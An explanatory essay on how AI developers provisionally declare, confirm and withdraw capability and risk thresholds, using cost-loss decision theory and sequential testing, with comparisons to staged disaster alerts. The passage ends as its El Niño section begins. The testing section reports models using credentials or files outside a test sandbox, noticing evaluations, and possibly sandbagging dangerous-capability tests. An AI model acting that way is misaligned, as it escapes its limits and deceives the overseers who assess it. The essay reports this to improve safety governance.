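# Provisional and staged declaration of AI capability and risk thresholds

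## What it means to declare a threshold provisionally

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems publish policies for handling systems that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. In these policies, a company sets thresholds, which are abilities or levels of risk named in advance, and commits to stronger safeguards once a system reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such policies in late 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds, and by June 2025 more than a dozen had published policies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

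A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a system has crossed it, and usually this can't be observed directly. Some developers therefore declare thresholds provisionally, which means they say that a system may have crossed a threshold, or that they will treat it as if it had, before anyone has established that it did. Stronger evidence may later lead them to confirm that the system crossed the threshold, or to withdraw the declaration because it did not. Similarly, agencies that warn of storms, earthquakes and famine issue staged alerts because a warning would often come too late to use if they waited for certainty.

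### What the thresholds measure

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests, for example, that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

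Older industries have numerical risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they are defined by harm, which is what people actually care about. Capability is only a proxy, since the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the system, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. A model that can design a pathogen has crossed the capability threshold, but it may pose very little risk if it runs on an isolated machine with three trusted users. However, risk estimates for AI are still poor, because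 AI regulators lack the failure records and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators can draw on. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

Developers can make declarations or forecasts about either kind of threshold. A declaration concerns an existing system, whether or not it is on sale, while a forecast concerns one that nobody has built yet. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it determined that the model did not need the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but forecast that near-future models might. Its later decision on Claude Opus 4 was a declaration because it concerned a model the company already had. Similarly, OpenAI described its preparations in June 2025 as its models approached a biology threshold,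 whereas its August 2026 statement about Astra concerned an unreleased model that its staff were already testing.

More testing could in principle settle whether a provisional declaration is correct, but a forecast can't be checked until the system exists. Developers have reason to build safeguards when they forecast that a threshold will be crossed, and to switch them on when they provisionally declare it crossed.

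An early-warning threshold is easier to measure than the threshold that matters and is set lower, so that a system reaches it first. The distance between the two levels is the safety buffer. Saying that a system has reached the early-warning level is both a declaration about that level and a forecast about the higher one.

### Why nobody sees the crossing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reproduces the biological threshold that Anthropic had in force in May 2025. A model meets the threshold if it could significantly assist people with a basic technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, compared with what they could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. For a decisive test of the threshold as written, evaluators would recruit novices, give the model to half of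 them, and see who acquired a weapon. This would be unethical, and it would take far too long, because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its successor about ten weeks later.

Developers fall back on proxy evidence: results on something measurable that stands in for the ability or harm of concern. They test models on written benchmarks and ask weapons experts to probe them. They also run uplift trials, which compare people working with an AI system to people working without it, on tasks harmless enough to allow. None of these methods is conclusive. The Frontier Model Forum points out that good advice may not be enough for a novice who still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The word "significantly" also has no agreed meaning. The Forum concludes that a single evaluation is unlikely to show unequivocally that a model has crossed the threshold, and that the field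 does not yet know which combination of results would.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's capabilities depend on context, prompting, connected tools and surrounding software. A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but one that fails with a clumsy prompt and no tools may still succeed for a more patient or better-equipped user. This makes it difficult to establish that a model has not crossed a threshold.

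A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models in November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate may well reflect a real improvement, but one would see roughly the same result if the model held back whenever it suspected a test, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell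 which explanation is right.

Those figures concern conduct, but the same worry applies to ability. A model could appear safely below a threshold by deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) raised this concern about the biology results of OpenAI's November 2026 models, though more from a general worry than from anything in the scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may be aware of evaluation more often, than the company believes. There is now fairly good evidence that models notice tests, but these documents contain no evidence that a model has failed a dangerous-capability test on purpose.

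One could avoid all this by defining the threshold as something a person can compute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does so for the automation of AI research. The rule uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. It takes the points per year that a new model gains over an earlier leading model, released at least three months before, and checks whether that rate is five times a baseline rate. Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on April 7, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 the previous November. That works out at about 44 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline, so Mythos did not cross. (A comparison with a nearer model, which had scored 152 only 61 days earlier, gives 3.29 times.)

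Anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation. But Anthropic computed these scores from its own selection of benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable with the public index. Under a rule like this, one can also be sure whether the index jumped and still be unsure whether AI systems are automating research.

### The states of a declaration

A declaration can stand in any of five states.

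| State | What the developer or regulator claims | What happens to safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | The evidence places the system below the threshold | Existing safeguards continue |
| Cannot be ruled out | The evidence does not place the system below the threshold | Depends on the rule in force |
| Treated as crossed | Nothing about the system's ability; this is a decision to act as if it had crossed | Stronger safeguards apply |
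| Confirmed | Stronger evidence shows that the system crossed | Stronger safeguards continue |
| Withdrawn | Later evidence shows that the system had not crossed | The stronger safeguards may end |

Saying that a model may have crossed a threshold because the evidence cannot rule it out is a weaker claim than saying that it has crossed. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes the weaker claim about Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold. A company can truthfully make that claim about a model that it expects to fall short, or about one that it has barely tested, but it needs positive evidence to say that a model has crossed. Further testing can settle the question by showing that the model has crossed the threshold or by ruling that out.

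The two claims can still trigger the same safeguards under a rule-out standard, which applies safeguards unless the evidence shows that the system has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time of Claude Opus 4 used this standard. It required the higher protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections on Claude Opus 4 while stating that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Someone who knew only that the protections were in place could therefore infer very little about what the model could do.

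The line between "not crossed" and "cannot be ruled out" is less clear than the table suggests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to synthesise a known weapon, which is the company's first chemical and biological threshold. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the second, which concerns replacing the rare expertise needed for novel weapons. Whether that counts as "not crossed" depends on how much uncertainty the rule allows. Under a strict enough rule-out standard, the same evidence and judgement would put the model above the second threshold for purposes of safeguards.

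Confirming that a model meets a threshold also involves judgement. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by thezvi, OpenAI determined that both of its new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also found that the larger model, Astra, meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that the smaller one, Sol, does not. OpenAI did not qualify these findings with "cannot rule out". Yet no model successfully attacked a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI may still be right that the models qualify, but its verdict depends on how it interpreted mixed results.

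### False alarms and missed crossings

A false alarm is a declaration that a system has crossed a threshold when it has not. A missed crossing is one that nobody declares in time to act on. The Frontier Model Forum refers to both problems when it explains that developers write "if-then" rules to avoid investing in safeguards prematurely or delaying when capabilities come close to a critical level.

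A false alarm makes the developer spend engineering time and computing power on safeguards, and users find that the system refuses legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters on Fable 5.1 would keep blocking some benign requests out of caution. Infobae reports that OpenAI conceded that its stricter cyber restrictions limit some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than their predecessor even on cyber tasks that OpenAI permits.

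These burdens arise whether or not the alarm is true, but when it is false they bring no protection. Fable 5.2 gives some idea of the scale. In Anthropic's early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that the company describes as equally robust. If both statements hold, more than half of the earlier refusals provided no protection.

The harm from a missed crossing falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of an attack that the model made easier. The developer may face lawsuits or damage to its reputation, but it bears only a small share of the harm, so a company that judges its own models has a reason to lean towards "not crossed". Koessler and colleagues favour fixing thresholds in advance partly because companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that a risk was acceptable. They also recognise that once the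 limit is fixed, companies may be tempted to produce a low estimate of the risk instead.

Missed crossings endanger the public, but false alarms may do so too, in addition to the commercial harm they cause. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. If that is right, locking defenders out because of a false alarm also makes the public less secure.

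### Five questions for comparing designs

1. What evidence triggers the declaration? A design can name a single computation, as the index rule does, or ask someone to weigh many results together, as the Frontier Model Forum advises for biology. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a standard for risk thresholds that would serve any kind: evaluators with access to the same resources should agree on the verdict. Practice often falls short of it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the second biological threshold, and then asked what higher score would have counted as crossing.

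2. How sure must one be? A rule-out standard demands little evidence to declare and a great deal to clear a model. A rule that waits for positive proof does the reverse. The sensible level depends on how costly each error is, a trade-off that decision theory can make exact.

3. What measures follow? They can range from extra evaluations, through notifying a board or regulator, to a halt. After its statement on Astra, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements. Measures that are cheap to reverse are easier to justify on thin evidence.

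4. Who confirms the declaration, and by when? Under the edition of Anthropic's policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the chief executive and an internal officer make the final determination. Outsiders may disagree. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 stays below its threshold for accelerating AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that AI speeds up such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. METR's figure concerned a different internal model of similar ability, so it does not settle the dispute, but a design that leaves confirmation to the developer gives the objection nowhere to go. Deadlines matter as well: Anthropic promised to continue evaluating Claude Opus 4 and named no date.

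5. How does withdrawal work? Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections on Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not crossed, without saying what evidence would be enough. A threshold can also stop applying to a model when nobody has found the original declaration mistaken. Amazon compares its models with whatever tools are publicly available, so a model could drop below the line simply because other tools improved. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this by fixing the comparison at the tools of 2021. And a developer can reword the threshold itself, as Anthropic did by August 2026 for research automation and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Unless a developer keeps such changes separate from withdrawals, nobody can later count how many of its alarms were false.

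## How sure to be before declaring

Economists who study weather forecasts have worked out how likely an event must be before it is worth paying for protection. Suppose gritting a road tonight costs a highway authority *C*, whether or not ice forms. If the authority doesn't grit and ice forms, the accidents and delays cost *L*. When the probability of ice is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the authority should grit whenever *pL* is greater than *C*, which means whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

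*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits this cost-loss rule to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). Jack Thompson worked at the US Weather Bureau, and Glahn (2004), a later colleague, counts Thompson's 1952 paper among the landmarks of the field. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson traces the idea back to Ångström in 1922.

In practice the ratio of cost to loss tends to be low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter, and *GenCast* gives roughly 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. People with ratios like these should often act on a probability of a few percent, so most of their precautions will prove unnecessary. Roulston and Smith apply this to Aesop's shepherd in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Each time six villagers run up the hill, they lose an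 hour's work, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks there is a 10% chance of one, even though up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false. So a false alarm does not show that raising it was wrong.

People with different cost-loss ratios should act at different probabilities. Richardson found that a yes-or-no rain forecast from the European weather centre gave users with a ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but gave those below 0.2 or above 0.6 nothing. All of them did better with a probability, because each could then choose when to act. Likewise, a declaration of only "crossed" or "not crossed" for an AI threshold can't suit both a power company and a games studio, because they have very different amounts to lose from a cyberattack.

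The rule also works for small decisions. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to the choice of whether to send an answer for review before releasing it. If the probability of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

### Provisional and full measures

The simple rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss, which AI safeguards rarely do. If measures prevent only a fraction *r* of the loss, they reduce the expected loss by *rpL*, so they are worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/(*rL*).

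In an invented example, a crossing with no safeguards causes a loss of 100, and *p* is the probability that the threshold has been crossed. Provisional measures, such as stricter filters and limited access, cost 4 and prevent 60% of the loss. Full measures cost 20 and prevent 95%. Provisional measures beat doing nothing when *p* is above 4/60, or about 6.7%. Full measures beat doing nothing when *p* is above 20/95, or about 21%, but provisional measures still have the lower expected total cost at that point. That total is 4 + 40*p* for provisional measures and 20 + 5*p* for full measures, so full measures become the better choice only when *p* is above 16/35, or about 46%.

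The developer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that its new model has crossed the threshold, which is too low to justify any measures. It then runs a quick screening test, which is positive for 90% of models that have crossed (its sensitivity) and for 20% of models that have not (its false-positive rate). Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would have crossed. The test would be positive for 450 of those 500 and for 1,900 of the other 9,500. A model that tests positive therefore has a 450 in 2,350 chance of having crossed, or about 19%. This is high enough to justify provisional measures but far too low to justify full ones, so the developer declares provisionally.

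The developer next runs a slower, more careful follow-up test, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, whose errors are independent of the screening test's. Of the 2,350 models under provisional measures, 455 test positive again, including 360 that have crossed the threshold and 95 that have not. Each of these models has about a 79% probability of having crossed, so the developer confirms the declaration and brings in full measures. The remaining 1,895 models test negative, including 90 that have crossed. Each of these has about a 4.7% probability of having crossed, so the developer withdraws the declaration.

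| Evidence so far | Probability of crossing | Expected cost of no measures | Provisional measures | Full measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | **5.0** | 6.0 | 20.3 |
| Screening positive | 19% | 19.1 | **11.7** | 21.0 |
| Both tests positive | 79% | 79.1 | 35.6 | **24.0** |
| Screening positive, follow-up negative | 4.7% | **4.7** | 5.9 | 20.2 |

The bold figure in each row is the lowest cost. With no testing at all, the developer would do nothing, at an average cost of 5 per model. Screening alone, followed by provisional measures after a positive result, brings this down to 3.24. Adding the follow-up test brings it down to 2.49 if the result arrives at once, and saves less the longer it takes. (None of this counts the cost of the tests themselves.)

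About 81% of the provisional declarations in this example are false alarms, but provisional declarations are still worth making. Even with them, 28% of the models that have crossed the threshold end up without safeguards, because the screening test misses 50 of the 500 and the developer wrongly withdraws the declarations for another 90.

### When the tests share a flaw

The jump from 19% to 79% depends on the two tests' errors being independent. They would not be independent if the test writers drew on the same published material and some models had memorised it, because a model that passed the screening test from memory would tend to pass the follow-up test too.

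Suppose the follow-up test's overall false-positive rate stays at 5%, which is 475 of the 9,500 models that have not crossed, but all 475 are models that the screening test also got wrong. Then 360 models that have crossed and 475 that have not will test positive twice. A model with two positive results therefore has a 43% probability of having crossed, below the 46% needed for full measures. The number of false confirmations has risen fivefold, although neither test has a higher error rate on its own.

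Two tests can also miss a crossing for the same reason. If their errors are independent, only 10 of the 500 models that have crossed will test negative on both. But both tests might miss a model that deliberately underperforms on dangerous tasks, or one that both teams prompted badly. If the follow-up test misses every crossing that the screening test missed, the number rises to 50, and the second negative result gives the developer no further reason to think a model has not crossed.

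Developers can look for shared false positives by running both tests on older models that clearly fall short of the threshold and seeing whether the same ones pass. Shared false negatives are harder to find because that would take a set of models known to have crossed the threshold, and nobody has one.

### Ruling a crossing out

A rule-out standard reverses the burden of proof by requiring safeguards unless good evidence shows that the model has not crossed the threshold. The developer can then avoid safeguards only by testing well. If safeguards were required only after proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer could avoid them by testing less.

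No evidence can bring the probability to zero, so the rule-out standard has to specify how low is low enough. In the example above, provisional measures become worthwhile when the probability reaches 6.7%. Someone who insists on them until the probability is below 1% is behaving as if the harm from an unguarded crossing were about 670 instead of 100. That may well be reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about how bad the harm would be, and people who disagree about rule-out standards may be disagreeing about that judgment.

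Showing that a model can't do something takes many trials. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *s*, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *s*) to the power *n*. When *s* is 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 failures, and it is even lower when *s* is higher. About 300 straight failures therefore exclude a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the success rate after *n* straight failures is about 3/*n*, so it takes about 60 failures to exclude rates above 5% and about 3,000 to exclude rates above 0.1%. If one trial succeeds, excluding a rate above 1% takes more than 470 trials instead of about 300.

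A short test supports a much weaker conclusion. Suppose a model fails all 15 challenges in a set. If we treat each challenge as one trial drawn from a larger pool of similar challenges, the result rules out only success rates above about 18%.

Three hundred failures may also be weaker evidence than they appear. If testers run one bad prompt 300 times, they learn mostly about that prompt. The result covers only the tools and time the testers allowed. And a 1% success rate isn't necessarily low. An attacker who can try 300 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

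### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

The developer doesn't have to choose the number of trials in advance. With a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, the developer checks the evidence after each trial and then declares that the threshold has been reached, clears the model, or runs another trial.

To use it, the developer chooses two success rates, for example 2% for a model that is safely below the threshold and 10% for one that has crossed it. The developer then tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far would be at 10% than at 2%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 5 (10% divided by 2%), and each failure multiplies it by about 0.92 (90% divided by 98%).

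The developer also chooses the acceptable probability of a false alarm, α, and of a missed crossing, β. It declares a crossing when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α and clears the model when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 1%, these boundaries are 19.8 and about 0.011. Two successes in the first four runs are enough to declare a crossing. Clearing the model takes 54 failures in a row, and one early success adds about 19 to the number of failures needed. Clearing takes longer partly because the developer has chosen to tolerate fewer missed crossings than false alarms, and partly because failures are common at either rate, so each one changes the ratio only slightly.

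Testing continues while the ratio is between the boundaries, which corresponds to the state "cannot be ruled out". Testers can look at the results as often as they like without raising the error rates above the ones they chose, whereas stopping an ordinary test when the results look good does raise them. If the true success rate is one of the two named, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average. But if it is between them, at around 5%, the ratio doesn't drift toward either boundary, and testing can go on for a long time. The developer therefore needs a deadline and a rule for what to do if the test is still undecided then. Under a rule-out standard, that rule would be to keep the safeguards.

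Likelihood ratios also show how little evidence a provisional declaration needs. In the earlier example, which starts from a 5% probability that the threshold has been crossed, the results justify provisional measures if they are only about 1.4 times as probable when it has been crossed as when it hasn't. To justify full measures, they have to be 16 times as probable.

### Watching a series of models

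Wald's test assumes that the answer stays the same while the evidence comes in. This is reasonable for one model, but developers release new ones every few months, and any of them could be the first to cross the threshold. The problem is to notice a change soon after it happens without raising too many false alarms. Statisticians call this quickest change detection.

In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for detecting when a production process had gone wrong. The inspector keeps a running score that rises with each result suggesting a change and falls with each reassuring one, and an alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen level. The score never goes below zero, so years of good results can't cancel out signs of a recent fault.

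With the screening test from the example, a developer could raise the alarm after a single positive result. It would then have a false alarm about once in every 5 models that have not crossed the threshold, and would notice a real crossing after 1.1 models on average, counting the one that crossed. If it waited for two positive results in a row, it would have a false alarm only about once in every 30 such models, but would take 2.3 models on average to notice a crossing. With a release every ten weeks, that adds about twelve weeks. Whether six times fewer false alarms justify the delay again depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

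Albert Shiryaev, a Soviet mathematician, framed the problem in terms of probability in the early 1960s. To apply his approach, a developer starts with the chance that each new model is the first to cross the threshold, then updates the probability that a crossing has happened after each test. Suppose that chance is 5%, and that four successive models test negative, negative, positive and positive. The probability that a crossing has happened is about 0.7% after each of the first two results, 21% after the third and 60% after the fourth. The developer would declare provisionally at the third model and move to full measures at the fourth. If the fourth result had been negative, the probability would have fallen to about 4%. Shiryaev showed that the best policy is to raise the alarm when this probability passes a fixed level, which is lower when delay does more harm and higher when false alarms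 do.

Both methods assume that once one model has crossed the threshold, its successors have too. They also assume that errors on different models are independent, which is false if the developer reuses a flawed test.

Ziosi and colleagues describe how some developers measure a new model's risk only against their own previous model or a competitor's. Each step can then look small while the total risk keeps growing, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic. A developer that accumulates evidence in a running score, or compares every model to a fixed baseline, is more likely to notice the growth.

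### Why withdrawal needs a lower level

The probability at which a developer withdraws a declaration should be lower than the one that justified making it, because some of the cost of safeguards comes from setting them up, and switching them off doesn't recover that money. Suppose that half of the 4 units in the example goes to building the provisional measures and half to running them. Before declaring, the developer compares the full 4 units with the loss prevented and gets a level of 6.7%. Afterwards it can save only the running cost of 2, so keeping the measures is worthwhile at any probability above 3.3%. The negative follow-up test, which left the probability at 4.7%, would then not justify withdrawing, and the developer should keep the safeguards on while it looks for better evidence.

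A gap between the two levels also prevents the developer from repeatedly declaring and withdrawing. If it does both at 6.7%, a model whose estimate moves between 6% and 7% will gain or lose its safeguards each time the estimate crosses that level, and customers will find it hard to plan. A third reason for the gap is that some withdrawals can't be reversed. A company can restore a filter a week after lifting it, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them.

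The developer may also want the follow-up test to come back negative. If it can repeat the test until that happens, it will eventually get a negative result by chance. Naming the test and the required result at the time of the declaration would prevent this.

The gap can also make a provisional declaration hard to withdraw. In the example, the developer started at 5%, above the 3.3% needed to withdraw, so a model that has been under suspicion has to look safer than an untested one. If no available test can bring the probability that low, the provisional declaration becomes permanent without anyone having confirmed it. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing provisional measures that cost little to keep running, or by investing in a better follow-up test before they need it.

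### Extreme losses, uncertain probabilities and costly false alarms

The cost-loss rule is harder to apply to AI than to gritting roads. Richardson points out that it requires numbers for the consequences and assumes the user is risk-neutral, caring only about average expense over many occasions. A highway authority can average over the icy nights it faces every winter, but a society that suffers an engineered pandemic may not have later occasions over which to average the loss.

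The answer also depends heavily on the size of the loss. If an unguarded crossing causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged, provisional measures are worthwhile above a probability of 0.07% and full measures above 0.46%. The developer should then impose full measures on a new model before running any test. Even after two independent negative results, which lower the probability to 0.14%, provisional measures would be worth keeping. So for extreme losses the cost-loss rule becomes a strict rule-out standard. I think this is the best argument for such a standard, but it also means that whoever estimates the loss largely decides the outcome, and for the worst harms that estimate may be little more than a guess.

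The probabilities are uncertain too. Richardson notes that weather forecasters can correct biased probabilities by comparing them with what happened. Forecasters have thousands of outcomes to learn from, but AI developers have no such record. In the example, a positive screening result leads to 19% only because the developer started at 5%. A developer who started at 1% would reach about 4% and take no measures, while one who started at 20% would reach 53% and go straight to full measures.

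After a positive screening result, provisional measures have the lowest expected loss for anyone who initially put the probability of a crossing between about 1.6% and 16%. People whose initial estimates differ tenfold can therefore agree on the provisional step while still disagreeing about how likely a crossing is. Declaring in two stages leaves much more room for this kind of agreement than a single yes-or-no decision does.

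False alarms may do more harm than the example assumes. If safeguards stop defenders from finding software flaws, some of that harm falls on the public. In the example, provisional measures bring a loss of 4 if the model has not crossed the threshold and a net gain of 56 (60 minus 4) if it has. They are worth taking when *p* is greater than the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of that loss and the net gain, which is again 4/60, or 6.7%. If the harm to defenders raises the loss from a false alarm to 12 and the net gain stays at 56, *p* must be above about 18%, and the 19% from a positive screening test is only just high enough.

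Repeated false alarms can also make people stop responding. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that fewer people comply when the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and users who are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, the best warning threshold is a probability of about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half compared with a threshold of 1%. When the event is rare and users are very intolerant, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because hardly any forecasts are certain enough to persuade them. Roulston and Smith chose the compliance curve for illustration and say that the real one is poorly understood. Their result matters most for declarations that depend on other people acting, such as by patching their systems. It matters less for a filter that the developer runs on its own servers, which works whether or not anyone believes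 the declaration.

Finally, the probability at which the cost-loss rule favors declaring depends on whose losses are counted. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own loss from an unguarded crossing is 10, and provisional measures aren't worthwhile for it until the probability reaches 67%. A company that followed the rule but counted only its own losses could therefore declare far too late for everyone else.

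### Should anyone write the numbers down?

Some researchers want developers or regulators to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons. Developers or regulators can compare the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to ignore a risk estimate later. Finally, a numerical limit leaves companies free to find cheaper ways to stay under it, whereas a rule requiring particular safeguards might lock in bad ones.

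Koessler and colleagues' main objection is still the poor quality of risk estimates for AI. There are few past failures to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. To make it harder for a company to produce a conveniently low estimate, the researchers suggest asking separate assessors about each step towards a biological attack, so that no one person controls the overall estimate.

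Choosing the number is difficult even in industries with better data. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Some regulators also reject the risk neutrality of the cost-loss rule. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people and one in 10 million for an accident that kills 100, so a tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold. A limit's scope also matters. US launch regulators replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic release and blast, with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about as strict overall. An AI developer that applied one number to each of a dozen kinds of misuse would accept a total risk much higher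 than that number.

Later work has mostly called for explicit numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a compromise in which developers describe the severity of harm in words, through scenarios, and give each scenario a numerical probability. It argues that regulators should ideally set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, developers set one implicitly through their choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't tell what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It accepts that the science is immature but argues that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it states one.

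This reply is convincing within limits. A developer that sees a 5% chance of a threshold crossing, and declines to spend 4 units on measures that would prevent 60% of the loss, is acting as if the loss were below about 133 units. Writing that figure down would let other people dispute it, though it would not make the figure more accurate.

Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious, warning that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for public goods and for harms that are hard to quantify. They mention an alternative from climate and disaster planning, robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of optimising for one best estimate. The range of 1.6% to 16% above is a small example of this approach. However, Ziosi and colleagues say these techniques remain largely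 untested for frontier AI.

A safety margin is another way to allow for bad estimates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one to cover weak testing, later improvements in a model and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests setting the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk rather than a "severe" one. It also recommends that some thresholds be assessed without counting a model's guardrails, because users can often get around them. A wider margin causes more false alarms, so choosing its size means judging whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse.

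For now, Koessler and colleagues want numerical thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, possibly with outside evaluators. This suits rough estimates fairly well, since an estimate that is ten times too high leads to some extra testing but doesn't halt a release. An estimate that is ten times too low is more dangerous because it triggers no action.

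## Staged alerts for El Niño, tornadoes, earthquakes and famine

Public agencies issue staged alerts at very different levels of certainty. Japan asks people to prepare for a giant earthquake when the chance of one in the coming week is well under 1%. Australia's weather bureau used to wait until an El Niño was about 50% likely before announcing the lowest stage of its alert. The table compares four systems on the five questions.

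| | El Niño (US) | Tornadoes (US) | Nankai Trough (Japan) | Famine (international) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that triggers it | Warm water, a matching change in the atmosphere, and a forecast that the warmth will last | Rotation on radar, or a sighting | A large earthquake or unusual plate movement | Data on hunger, malnutrition and deaths |
| How sure | No fixed probability for a watch; for an advisory, El Niño conditions must be present | No fixed probability | A chance "higher than normal" | "Solid" or "reasonable" evidence |
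| Measures | Each user decides | Take shelter at once | Check supplies and escape routes; some people evacuate at the top stage | Governments and donors decide |
| Who confirms, and when | The same agency, after five overlapping seasons | The same agency, from spotters and damage surveys | Nobody; the earthquake comes or it doesn't | A review committee, before the famine classification stands |
| How it ends | Final advisory | Expiry or early cancellation | Expiry, usually after a week | A new analysis |

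### El Niño

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that comes every few years and shifts rain and storms around the world. La Niña is the corresponding cooling. The Climate Prediction Center at the US agency NOAA tracks both, and its page *El Niño and La Niña Alert System* describes the stages. The centre issues a watch when conditions favour El Niño developing within six months. It issues an advisory when El Niño conditions are present and it expects them to continue, and a final advisory once they have ended.

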